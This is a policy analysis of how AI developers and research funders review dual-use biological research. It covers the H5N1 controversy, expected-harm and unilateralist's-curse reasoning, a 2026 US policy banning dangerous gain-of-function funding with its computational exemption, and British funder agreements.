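# Aligning risk-benefit review requirements across AI developers and research funders internationally

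## What a risk-benefit review is and why agreement between reviewers matters

A risk-benefit review is a structured judgement of whether a project's expected benefits justify its risks, made before the project is funded, before it starts or before its results are released. Government agencies, foundations and vaccine funders review the research they pay for, and AI companies review their own models. One project can fall under several of these reviews. For example, a university group might train a model using a government grant and foundation money, then publish the result worldwide. Reviewers define risk differently, carry out their reviews at different stages and have different powers to enforce their decisions. Aligning the reviews means making them similar enough that a hazardous project cannot avoid scrutiny by moving to a laxer reviewer, and a sound project does not have to answer the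 same question repeatedly.

In this report, a funder is an organization that pays for research it does not carry out itself, and a developer is the company, university or institute that trains an AI model and decides on its release.

Most of the reviews grew out of concern about dual-use research, which has a legitimate purpose but produces results that someone could also use to cause serious harm. In 2001 Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse populations made a mousepox virus that killed vaccinated mice, and critics worried that the same change might help smallpox evade its vaccine. *Gain-of-Function Research*, by the bioethicist Selgelid (2016), points out that almost any research is dual-use if the phrase is taken broadly. The narrower label "dual-use research of concern" covers work whose misuse would be exceptionally severe.

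A growing share of such work is in silico research, which is done entirely by computation. Its main tool is the biological AI model, which is trained mainly on biological data such as protein or genome sequences to predict or design biological molecules. *Governance strategies for biological AI* (Lu and Lewis, 2025) gives two examples that anyone can download: ESM3, which designs new proteins, and Evo 2, which can design genomes up to the size of a bacterium's. It also describes a drug-discovery model that produced more than 40,000 candidate poisons after its makers rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim of biological models as easing or replacing complex laboratory work. This makes review harder because reviewers are used to checking physical safeguards, such as containment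 levels and secure storage of virus stocks, which don't apply to a computation.

### When reviewers decide

Reviewers can change a study most before it is funded, which is also when they know least about it. Some scientists have objected to rules about what a study is "reasonably anticipated" to produce, arguing that nobody can know the properties of a pathogen that nobody has made. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, replies that anticipation is unavoidable because it makes no sense to finish an experiment to learn whether one should have started it.

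AI projects add a second point for review, before training. A funded developer still has to choose the data and the size of the model, and Lu and Lewis note that such choices can lower the risk. After training, the capability is stored in a file that people can copy.

Reviews during a project deal with surprises. When the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded coronavirus work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, its grant terms required the researchers to stop and report back if an engineered virus grew to more than ten times the concentration of the unmodified strain.

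The last moment for a review is before publication or release, and the best-known case shows how difficult a review can be at that stage. In late 2011 a US advisory board, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), read two draft papers on making H5N1 bird flu transmissible between ferrets. It recommended that the journals leave out some details, then reversed itself in March 2012, unanimously on one paper and by 12 votes to 6 on the other. By then the work was finished and widely known. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, argue that late attempts at secrecy can draw attention to the information they are meant to protect, and that scientists should try to foresee the hazard before the work begins.

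A late review is more useful for AI models, because testers can examine the finished product. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons. But a developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) cannot recall them after a later review.

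A single rule can cover several of these moments. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), for example, covers funding, conduct and publication.

### What stands behind the answer

A refusal matters only to the extent that it can be enforced. Law binds everyone in a jurisdiction, regardless of who funds their research. A grant condition binds only those who accept the grant, and the usual penalty for breaking it is losing the money. Epstein stresses how much this limits American policy, since the executive branch cannot regulate privately funded research without statutory authority. A contract binds whoever signs it, so a private foundation can use one even though it has no public authority.

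Voluntary pledges are the weakest form, although they are quick to make. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers agreed to pause the disputed H5N1 experiments for 60 days. They extended the pause to about a year and then ended it themselves. Research funders have their own pledge, the Bio Funders' Compact. Twelve AI companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management in the industry was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to write parts of it into law.

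### Weighing benefit against risk

A risk-benefit review mainly compares a project's expected benefit with its expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a project would save 20 lives but could kill a million people if it went badly wrong. If the probability of disaster is one in a million, the expected harm is 1 death and the project looks worth doing. If it is one in ten thousand, the expected harm is 100 deaths and the project looks indefensible. The expected harm equals the benefit at a probability of one in 50,000, and no one can tell from experience whether the risk of a particular experiment is above or below that.

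The project's expected net benefit must also exceed that of its alternatives. Suppose a safer project on the same budget would save 15 lives at no risk to the public. The risky project's added benefit is then only 5 lives, and the break-even probability drops to one in 200,000. At one in 100,000, the risky project would still pass the simple test, with 20 lives saved against 10 expected deaths, but its net gain of 10 lives is smaller than the safer project's 15.

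Experts disagree about how widely a risk-benefit review should look for safer alternatives. The US health department's 2013 rules for H5N1 research required that no safer method could answer "the same scientific question". The epidemiologists Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, wanted a broader test, based on the Nuremberg Code on human experiments, of whether the same money could buy the same public health benefit more safely. Evans (2018), in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, likewise objects that the official principle does not account for how different experiments can promote the same values. The broader test is better for a funder, which is choosing how to spend a budget and is not committed to one question. It is also harder to apply, because a reviewer must compare a proposal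 with projects that nobody has submitted.

Real estimates of the risk diverge far more than the invented ones. Lipsitch and Galvani assumed two laboratory-acquired infections per 1,000 laboratory-years. At that rate, ten laboratories working for a decade would have a nearly 20% chance of at least one infection, and each infection had a modelled 5% to 60% chance of starting an outbreak. Multiplying these gives the whole programme a roughly 1% to 11% chance of causing an outbreak. Selgelid reports a related calculation by Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, which put the expected toll at between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the ferret studies, estimated one pandemic every 33 billion years after allowing for the special precautions in his own laboratory.

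Part of the gap comes from what each estimate includes. *Risk and Benefit Analysis of Gain of Function Research*, which the US government commissioned from Gryphon Scientific, estimated a yearly probability of 0.002% to 0.1% that an accident in American research of this type would cause a pandemic. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, doubled that figure to account for deliberate misuse, then quadrupled the result to cover other countries, giving 0.016% to 0.8%.

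Reviewers assess benefits even less precisely than risks. Gryphon described benefits in words because it lacked the data to quantify them, so readers had to weigh a description against a probability. Selgelid adds that even perfect numbers would not settle the matter, because people may reasonably disagree about whether scientific knowledge has value in itself or only through the lives it saves. Lu and Lewis argue that the dual-use framing leads policymakers to treat benefits as whatever remains after risks are controlled, when they could be investing to secure them.

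### The unilateralist's curse

Since careful reviewers can disagree this much, it matters how their decisions combine. The main argument for alignment comes from the philosophers Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They consider a group of agents, any one of whom can go ahead with a project that affects everyone. All of them want to proceed only if the project's true value *V* is positive, but each sees *V* plus a random error of their own. If the project is in fact harmful, each agent has some probability *p* of judging it worthwhile. With *n* independent agents, the probability that at least one does so is

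1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

For five funders who each wrongly approve a hazardous project 10% of the time, this comes to 41%. For ten funders it is 65%.

In the model, no agent is greedy or reckless, and errors are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. But the most optimistic estimate decides the outcome, and the more agents there are, the further that estimate tends to be above the truth. Auction theorists call this effect the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder tends to have overvalued the prize.

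Research funding fits the model fairly well, because an applicant refused by one funder can try another. The US government dealt with this problem among its own agencies in 2014, when it paused funding for certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. Only the health department had funded the disputed research, but the pause covered every agency so that nobody would think another could fund what the health department could not. No one has that authority across countries. Bostrom and colleagues observe that if scientists simply defer to national law, the curse recurs among countries, and the country with the most optimistic view permits the work. In *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020) called for a significant effort towards a common international approach, partly because the pathogens concerned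 would not stop at a border.

Agents can lift the curse by pooling what they know or by accepting a majority vote. They can also do it without talking to each other, if each requires a higher estimated benefit before acting. In one version of the model, where true values and errors both have a standard deviation of one, each of two agents should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if its estimate is above 1. A funder could in principle apply this rule alone, but it would need to know how many others might be offered the project. It would also need a numerical estimate of the project's value, which the Gryphon exercise showed is hard to get.

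### Where the argument weakens

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but doubts that the curse matters often. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the problem. Institutions already correct many individual errors in this way. Armstrong expects the curse to matter where they don't, namely with small chances of extreme harm, in poorly regulated areas and with new technologies. Risky pathogen research and advanced AI both fit that description, so the curse is still a concern for both.

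Bostrom and colleagues also raise a historical objection to their own argument. Much progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries would have outvoted them, and Daniel Ellsberg would probably have lost a vote among officials on whether to leak the Pentagon Papers. They answer that people may remember the mavericks' successes better than their failures, and that older societies discouraged independent action so strongly that some excess of it was beneficial.

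The strongest objection for the design of reviews is that vetoes also multiply errors. If all five funders must approve and each wrongly refuses a good project 10% of the time, 41% of good projects are blocked. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz worked through the case of two reviewers in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985). If each reviewer approves a project with probability *p*, it goes ahead with probability *p*(2 − *p*) when one approval is enough and *p*² when both are needed. If each reviewer approves 90% of good projects and 10% of bad ones, then 99% of good projects and 19% of bad ones go ahead when one approval is enough, compared with 81% and 1% when both are needed.

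With these numbers, requiring approval from both reviewers instead of one stops 18 more of every 100 bad projects, but also 18 more of every 100 good ones. The stricter rule is therefore worth having only if the total harm of the bad projects exceeds the total benefit of the good ones. Suppose 99 of every 100 proposals are good and save 20 lives each, or 1,980 in total. If the one bad proposal would cause 1,000 deaths in expectation, one approval should be enough. If it would cause 10,000, both reviewers should have to approve. So rules that suit ordinary science are poorly suited to the few projects with catastrophic potential, and vice versa.

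A shared standard changes the calculation again, because it leads all the reviewers to make the same errors. The table shows the results for five reviewers who each err 10% of the time in either direction.

| How the five decide | Hazardous project goes ahead | Good project fails |
|---|---|---|
| Any one approval is enough | 41% | 0.001% |
| Majority vote, independent errors | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All must approve | 0.001% | 41% |
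| All make the same judgement | 10% | 10% |

When all reviewers judge identically, hazardous projects are much less likely to go ahead than when applicants can keep looking for a reviewer who will approve them. Identical judgement is still much worse than a vote among reviewers who judge independently, and if a good project is wrongly rejected, its author has no other reviewer to turn to.

American experience suggests that a shared blind spot is a practical danger. From 2017 the US health department used one definition to decide which proposals needed its special review for enhanced pandemic pathogens, and only four proposals went through that review in seven years. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals that Epstein cites, 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might produce such pathogens. Either the respondents misunderstood the definition or it missed most of the research,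 and Epstein finds neither explanation reassuring.

### Three ways to align

Harmonisation means making different bodies' requirements the same, or close enough that one review satisfies them all. It saves applicants the most work but carries the greatest risk of shared error. Bodies can limit that risk by agreeing on the questions and the evidence while letting separate panels make the judgement.

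Under mutual recognition, each body keeps its own rules but accepts another's review as sufficient. This spares applicants repeated reviews and preserves variety in the rules. But if applicants can choose their reviewer, they need only one approval for every body to accept the project. This produces the unilateralist's curse, so mutual recognition is safe only among reviewers of similar strictness.

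A common minimum is a standard that every body must meet and may exceed. It is attractive because it raises the standards of the weakest reviewer. Suppose four funders each wrongly approve a hazardous project 2% of the time and a fifth does so 30% of the time. The chance that at least one approves it is 35%. Halving the error rate of the four careful funders reduces that chance only to 33%, whereas reducing the fifth funder's error rate to 5% lowers it to 12%. A common minimum has no effect on a funder that declines to adopt it.

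### Why biology has the most developed funder reviews

Biologists had a public scandal early, and the government was funding the work. After the ferret experiments, the US health department issued its 2013 framework, and Epstein shows that later American policies on enhanced pandemic pathogens kept its structure. A definition identifies which research needs special review, a list of principles sets out what that research must satisfy, and officials above the funding agency check the result. Under the 2013 framework, the agency could not fund research those officials rejected, but it could still decline research they approved. The principle that the potential benefits must justify the risks was not explicit until the NSABB's recommendations in 2016. Further policies followed in 2017 and 2024, and the U.S. Government replaced the whole series in July 2026.

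Companies pay for most frontier AI training themselves, so a public funder has no grant to withhold, and review has focused on the release of finished models. Many developers of biological AI models, however, are academics who depend on grants. Pannu and colleagues want evaluators of these models to learn from decades of dual-use study in biology, including its failures. They warn against copying lists of named pathogens, which are easy to follow but miss new combinations. They recommend testing instead for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make a pathogen more transmissible.

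## The 2026 United States policy for federally funded life sciences

In July 2026 the United States barred its agencies from funding one class of biological research and ordered a central review for a wider class of closely related research. The rules are in the *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) approved on July 20 and published on July 28. They apply to every federal agency that funds life sciences, including NIH, the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, and they cover federally funded research abroad.

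### From lists of pathogens to a general definition

The first government-wide policy, in 2012, required agencies to look for dual-use research of concern in the projects they funded. It covered 15 named agents and toxins and seven kinds of experiment. A 2014 policy gave universities a similar duty, and 2017 guidance created the separate review for enhanced pandemic pathogens. In May 2024, OSTP merged and widened these rules. COGR, an association of research universities, warned of "substantial new burdens", although Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) noted that the rules were narrower than a 2023 proposal. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the New York Times that Lipsitch, a longtime critic of federal oversight, gave the new policy an A minus because it was clearer and more specific than the old guidance.

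That policy took effect on May 6, 2025, one day after President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for its replacement. The order also suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, its term for work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in ways that could seriously harm society. NIH searched its grants for such work and suspended 40 projects in July 2025. About half involved tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable with antibiotics, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in Science. Other suspended projects studied antibodies without directly using a pathogen. Reason (2025) found that even critics of gain-of-function research objected to the list, because some of the bacteria and fungi on it posed minimal risk to the public. The 2026 policy largely keeps the order's wording, so these suspensions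 are the best available evidence of how officials may interpret it.

### What the policy prohibits

A project is DGOF research if it meets two conditions. The first is that it involves a biological agent and "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes:

1. making the agent's effects more harmful;
2. weakening a beneficial immune response or a vaccine's protection;
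3. making the agent resistant to useful treatments, or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. creating or reconstructing an eradicated or extinct agent.

The first outcome includes creating mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. Scientists disagree about whether it is too early to ban this work, and 虎嗅网 reported that no government had yet passed a law against it.

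The second condition is that the research could have "significant negative societal consequences", which include substantial harm to public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. A surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system would count, as would serious trade losses for an important crop. The harm can come from dangerous information as well as from a dangerous organism.

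The seven outcomes match the seven kinds of experiment in the 2012 policy almost word for word. In 2012 they applied to 15 agents and triggered a review. They now apply to any microorganism, toxin or infectious material that can harm living things, food, water, equipment or natural resources. Research that meets both conditions loses all federal support.

Dropping the list addresses the complaint, shared by Pannu and colleagues, that lists miss new combinations. But the second condition is now nearly the only thing that separates dangerous research from ordinary microbiology. For example, microbiologists routinely grow bacteria with an antibiotic to learn how resistance arises. Such a study achieves the third outcome by design, so its eligibility depends entirely on whether someone thinks the resistant strain could seriously harm society.

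The category just below banned research is "potential DGOF research", which could produce one of the seven outcomes but does not aim at it or carry a substantial risk of it. Under the policy, relevant experts would have to expect the outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. The policy does not give numerical thresholds for "substantial" or "non-trivial". Two reviewers could therefore agree that an experiment has a 5% chance of making a virus more transmissible but disagree about whether that risk is substantial, in which case the project must be refused, or only non-trivial, in which case it can go to review.

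| Type of research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| DGOF research | Prohibited |
| Potential DGOF research | Possible after central review |
| Research abroad involving an "entity of concern" | Prohibited |
| Other potentially threatening research in a country with inadequate oversight | Possible after the agency assesses the threat and the institution's oversight |

### How a proposal moves through review

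Before applying for federal money, the principal investigator, the scientist who leads the project, must decide whether the work is DGOF or potential DGOF research and attest to that decision in writing. If it might be either, the investigator and the university's institutional review entity carry out an initial risk-benefit analysis and send it with the proposal. The review entity must have at least five members with relevant scientific expertise and no conflict of interest. The policy encourages universities to add people from the local community. A designated official at the university then certifies the application as accurate, under penalty of law.

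The funding agency checks the attestations on the proposals it is considering and looks for hazardous work that investigators missed. If it wants to fund a potential DGOF project, it asks the investigator and the review entity for a full risk-benefit assessment and a risk mitigation plan. Reviewing in two stages saves effort because most applications are rejected for ordinary scientific reasons and never need the full assessment.

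The full assessment goes to the independent third-party review body, a single panel for the whole government. Its members are officials and specialists in fields including microbiology, clinical medicine, cybersecurity, ethics and law enforcement. The panel should give its recommendation within 90 days of receiving the material, "to the extent practicable". In a declared public health or agricultural emergency, or for work critical to national security, agency heads can request that the review be completed within 30 days.

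NIH director Jay Bhattacharya argued in the Wall Street Journal that funding agencies would no longer be reviewing their own work. The new body is more independent than a panel inside NIH, and it prevents applicants from looking for a more lenient agency. But the agencies set it up and government officials sit on it, so it is a third party only in relation to the agency and university involved in a given project. It also only makes recommendations, and the funding agency keeps responsibility for the final decision, as CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, points out. The policy does not specify whether an agency may fund a project that the body advised against, whereas under the 2013 H5N1 framework a refusal at a higher level was binding.

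Once a project is funded, the university's review entity checks at least annually that the investigator is following the mitigation plan. If the risk of a dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) result increases, the investigator should stop and notify the university and the agency. If the work may already be DGOF research, the investigator must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. Unlike the Wuhan grant, the new policy sets no numerical trigger, so researchers must use their judgement to recognise a dangerous result.

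The policy's controls are weakest at publication. Investigators must describe their precautions if a journal asks, but the policy only suggests that journals consider extra review for potential DGOF manuscripts. A mitigation plan can include telling a publisher about the work in advance.

### Where benefits count

The government has already weighed the risks and benefits of DGOF research. In the policy, it describes "clear cases" in which the benefits do not outweigh the risks and concludes that nobody should do such research under any circumstances. An applicant therefore cannot argue that a particular DGOF project is worth the danger.

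The ban depends on what an experiment produces and how bad the consequences could be, not on the probability of an escape. Suppose an experiment is certain to make a virus more transmissible, but the laboratory is so secure that the chance of an escape that kills a million people is one in a million. The expected harm is one death, but the agency could not fund the experiment even if it would save 20 lives. One reason to accept such a rule is that experts' estimates of the probability of an escape differ by many orders of magnitude, so a case-by-case calculation may be little better than a guess. However, the rule also blocks some projects whose benefits would exceed their risks.

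A footnote to the definition of DGOF research makes the ban less clear-cut. Under it, reviewers should weigh the possible harm to society against any contribution the research will make to medical countermeasures such as vaccines and drugs. The text supports two readings. Reviewers could weigh benefits while deciding whether a project meets the definition, which could let a valuable vaccine study escape the ban. Or they could apply the definition first, in which case a study that met it would be banned whatever its benefits.

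Reviews of potential DGOF research consider benefits more regularly, since both the initial and the full assessment must cover them. But the stated purpose of central review is to make sure that the project is not DGOF research, and a project's benefits do not help to classify it unless the footnote applies. The policy also leaves the review body to write its own criteria and, unlike the 2013 rules, does not require a comparison with safer ways of answering the same question.

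A risk-benefit review can be expedited only if the agency head already believes that the potential benefits exceed the potential risks, so a request to expedite it depends on an earlier risk-benefit judgement.

### Audits and penalties

Most of the system relies on investigators to attest that their work is harmless. To check them, the central body may randomly audit up to 25% of negative attestations each year, but the policy sets no minimum. If agencies received 10,000 negative attestations and ten were wrong, an audit at the full rate would examine 2,500 files and find two or three of the mistakes. At that rate, an investigator who filed one false attestation a year for five years would have a 76% chance of facing at least one audit. The system is therefore better at deterring repeated evasion than at catching a single error.

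An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding immediately and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. Officials may treat one researcher's violation as the university's own. New grant terms will also make compliance material to payment under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for public money.

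A university can lose its federal biology funding if an investigator wrongly clears a dangerous project, whereas wrongly reporting a harmless one delays the investigator by some months. Universities therefore have good reason to refer doubtful cases for review, which is what the government wants if there are few of them. If the definition is so vague that many cases are doubtful, the central body will struggle to meet its 90-day target, and some researchers will choose other subjects.

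### Foreign partners

The policy's other prohibition bars federal agencies from funding life sciences research in a country on the list of entities of concern, or research that a listed institution or person conducts elsewhere outside the United States. The intelligence, health, agriculture and foreign affairs chiefs maintain the list. 虎嗅网 reports that the ban covers researchers in China. The ban applies however safe or beneficial the project is.

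For research in other countries, the funding agency must check that the foreign institution meets US biosafety and biosecurity standards. The agency decides how closely to check based on the risk. The policy has no arrangement for accepting another government's review as a substitute. Even if a British or Japanese partner had already passed a demanding national review, the agency would still have to check that the partner met US standards. HHS, the US health department, sought alignment by inviting other countries to strengthen their standards and join the effort to end DGOF research.

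### Computational work and AI

Training a biological AI model can count as life sciences research under the policy, which defines the field to include genomics, proteomics and bioinformatics. But the policy does not prohibit "purely computational" research unless an entity of concern is involved. This exemption covers developing models and software and using them to design new biological agents. The rules for laboratory research apply once a proposal includes plans to make or modify an agent that came out of such work, if doing so would count as DGOF or potential DGOF research.

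A university group can use a federal grant to train a model that predicts how a virus might escape existing antibodies, run the model and publish its predictions without falling under the ban. If the group also proposes to make the predicted variants in a laboratory, that part of the project needs central review or is ineligible for funding. The exemption applies only to the ban, so the investigator must still submit an attestation with the grant application. DGOF research is defined as research "with a biological agent", so an investigator whose project has no laboratory work can normally attest that it is not DGOF.

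Drawing the line here is defensible because a computer file cannot infect anyone, and the same predictions can help vaccine designers prepare for new variants. The administration also wants more AI in biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* notes that biotechnology is a priority of the administration's Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI.

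The weakness of exempting purely computational projects is that the person who trains a model may not be the person who makes the organism. After a funded group publishes a model's weights, someone with no federal grant can use them, and the policy would not apply to the resulting laboratory work. A separate national policy on screening DNA orders, described in CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, may stop some of these users. The 2026 policy does not require testing a model for dangerous capabilities before release. It directs investigators to consider "informational" risks and counts an information hazard as a possible harm to society, but neither provision can stop an exempt project.

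The resulting rule is stricter about who developers work with than about what their models can do. An agency may fund a model that designs dangerous viruses if its developers work only with approved partners, but it may not fund a harmless model that predicts crop yields from plant genomes if a listed foreign institute does part of the work.

OSTP is to convene a group of agencies to monitor biology and AI, including in silico research. The policy gives the group no deadline and no power to stop or review a project. This falls short of what some supporters of the 2024 policy wanted. A New York Times opinion article, as summarised by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, praised that policy as the world's clearest set of rules for such science but urged the government to regulate AI tools that could help people create toxins or designer microbes. OSTP must review the 2026 policy at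 least every four years and take new technologies into account. Companies that train models without federal grants are subject to other rules.

### Research that others pay for

Any institution that receives federal life sciences money must check all of its life sciences research against the policy's definitions, including work that a foundation or company pays for. Each year it reports to its main federal funder any DGOF or potential DGOF research that has non-federal funding. The funder protects this information as proprietary where appropriate. The policy strongly encourages the institution to develop plans to stop DGOF research, but its funding ban applies only to federal money.

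A foundation can still fund a project that NIH must refuse, even in the same university department, and the government may not learn of it until the next annual report. By creating one review body, the policy has removed the unilateralist's curse among federal agencies, but not between those agencies and private funders.

Institutions with no federal funding have no duty to report. The policy encourages them to set up equivalent oversight, and failing to do so may affect their eligibility for later grants and contracts, but this matters little to a company that never intends to apply. But the policy's definition of a research institution includes companies, so an AI developer that accepts a federal life sciences grant takes on the same duties as a university.

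The government acknowledges in the policy's first footnote that stopping all DGOF research by American organisations would require a new statute. A working group of agencies is to explore the options.

NIH has proposed going further in the related area of biosafety. Its draft policy, published on August 19 in *Request for Comment* (NIH, 2026), would replace guidelines that date back nearly 50 years and cover research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. According to NIH's comparison of the two texts (2026), the new policy would cover laboratory research with a much wider set of hazards, including unmodified human pathogens and toxins. If an institution received any NIH funding, all its research of this kind would have to comply, whoever paid for it. The July policy, by contrast, mainly requires a federally funded university to report its privately funded work.

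The draft also lets research under another federal agency's authority proceed under that agency's oversight once the research has the necessary approvals. This is a small example of mutual recognition, although only within one government. The draft covers how to contain hazards safely, not whether a project's benefits justify them, and it applies only in laboratories, so it would not close the gap for AI models. Comments closed on October 19, and the final policy would take effect six months after publication, in April 2027 at the earliest.

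### How scientists received the policy

The government argues that the old rules were too weak and too complicated. Bhattacharya, quoted in Nextgov, gave three principles: some research is too risky to pursue, the whole biomedical enterprise must assess its risks, and everyone involved must be accountable for doing so. In its summary of the policy, the U.S. Government promises "a single, clear standard" in place of several complex and subjective ones, and says the policy is not meant to impede basic or applied research.

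Many scientists found the 2026 policy unclear. Lipsitch, who had praised the 2024 policy's clarity, told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that the possible ways of implementing the new one "range from too permissive to too restrictive". His criticism carries weight because he has long wanted stricter controls. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health had reported his cautious support for the executive order in May 2025, alongside other experts' worries about its vague wording, which the drafters then had more than a year to address.

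Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, told Reardon that the policy seemed intended "to put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious disease. She also objected that scientists run experiments because they cannot predict the results. Epstein's answer, that some anticipation is unavoidable, justifies asking for a forecast but is less persuasive as a defence of the penalties. An investigator can lose federal funding for five years for failing to recognise an unexpected DGOF result, and the definition is so broad that an honest investigator could miss one.

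The American Society for Microbiology argued instead that the ban creates its own risks. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the society's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, called for investment in safe facilities and training rather than a ban on research that could help detect, prevent and treat disease. The society represents the researchers who stand to lose grants, but the suspended tuberculosis projects support its concern. Better facilities would reduce the chance of an accident but would not protect against misuse of the published results.

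A critic in Infection Control Today (2026) asked what specific gap another oversight committee would fill. A fairly good answer is that very few proposals ever reached the 2017 review. The new policy's broad definition makes that failure less likely to recur, but it also covers research that few people consider dangerous.

### What was in force by December 2026

The policy's deadlines run from July 20. Agencies had 90 days, until October 18, 2026, to establish the central review body. They had 120 days, until November 17, to issue guidance to institutions, and officials had the same period to draw up the list of entities of concern. Universities have 180 days, until January 16, 2027, to create their review entities and introduce annual training. CITI Program points out that the policy is inconsistent about which institutions need a review entity. One passage requires one only at institutions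 whose research has DGOF potential, while another requires one wherever there is federal life sciences funding.

The policy is also inconsistent about the deadline for agency guidance, which is 180 days in its opening section and 120 in its implementation section. The longer deadline may apply to changes in agencies' own procedures and grant terms, and the shorter one to instructions for universities, but the policy does not make that distinction clear. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to grant holders, uses the 120-day deadline.

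Public evidence up to early December does not show whether the agencies met their October and November deadlines. On November 28, the University of Notre Dame's *Life Sciences Research* page cited the July policy but no agency guidance. University websites are often out of date, so this is only weak evidence of a delay. The page also gave researchers a contact address for an institutional review entity, which suggests that the university had begun preparing before the January deadline.

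The definition can easily expand in practice. The same page, for example, omits the condition about serious harm to society and describes research as ineligible if it seeks or risks any of the seven outcomes. Read that way, the ban would cover routine studies of antibiotic resistance. The page also describes each sponsor as having its own central review body, although there is supposed to be one for the whole government. Clear agency guidance could correct both errors.

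The executive order's suspension of DGOF funding remains in force until agencies have issued their guidance and the review body exists. NIH confirmed in July that projects it had paused would stay paused until both steps were complete, and that it would then process them under the new policy. A delay in either step prolongs the pause for every suspended project, including those the review body might quickly find harmless.

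## The Bio Funders' Compact and CEPI's form for AI projects

The American policy has little power over foundations and charities, but some of these funders have tried to align their reviews by agreement. The main current attempt is the International Bio Funders' Compact, a pledge to review biological research for safety and security before funding it. One signatory, the vaccine funder CEPI (the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations), has also written a risk form for AI projects. An earlier British agreement lasted about twenty years before its members' approaches diverged.

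### The British joint statement

Three British funders adopted a common policy on research misuse in September 2005. One of them, the Wellcome Trust, is a charity. The Medical Research Council (MRC) distributes public money, as does the third funder, the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council (BBSRC). *Managing risks of research misuse associated with grant funding activities* (Carr, 2006) gives budgets for the three that add up to about £1.2 billion a year.

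The funders drew on the views of 32 members of their own committees and on a US National Academies report that listed seven kinds of experiment needing expert review. BioWorld reported that the funders also hoped rigorous self-governance would let them avoid government regulation.

The policy made four changes. Applicants had to answer a question about possible misuse, and outside scientific reviewers had to consider it too. Funding committees received guidance on handling concerns, and the funders added misuse to their guidelines on good research practice. BBSRC, MRC and Wellcome Trust's *Managing Risks of Research Misuse* (2015), a revision of the policy, includes a fifth measure, a duty to tell the funder if a new risk appears during the project.

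The three funders therefore used the same questions but made their own decisions. They agreed not to fund proposals with a serious risk of misuse that no safeguard could resolve, but they expected such cases to be "extremely rare". They also presumed in favour of research. They considered creating and sharing knowledge a public good in itself, and thought extra rules should apply only to projects that gave "tangible cause for concern".

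Wellcome selected few proposals for extra security scrutiny. Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, reports that it had selected three by the end of 2006 and judged none to be of concern on balance. Between 2009 and early 2014 it selected two more and rejected both on scientific merit. Nature's publisher similarly identified dual-use potential in only 28 of 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008, about one in 2,600, and rejected none for that reason.

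Dangerous proposals may be that rare. But the review also depended on applicants and referees to recognise a danger, and Wellcome was among the many bodies that thought scientists needed more education about misuse. An honest applicant who does not see a danger will still answer the question wrongly. Rappert adds that funders and journals published little about the outcomes of their reviews, so outsiders cannot tell how much the reviewers missed.

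BBSRC and MRC have since revised the joint policy without Wellcome, partly because of advances in AI. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that includes both councils, announced a new question on grant applications from early 2026 in *How BBSRC and MRC manage risks of research misuse*. UKRI now applies one policy to everything it funds in biology and biomedicine. Under its *Policy statement on biological and biomedical research with potential misuse risk*, last updated in June 2026, expected benefits must "significantly outweigh" the risks, and researchers must consider safer methods first. Wellcome's *Biosafety, biosecurity and research misuse policy* also requires researchers to consider safer methods and justify riskier ones, but it sets no threshold for benefits.

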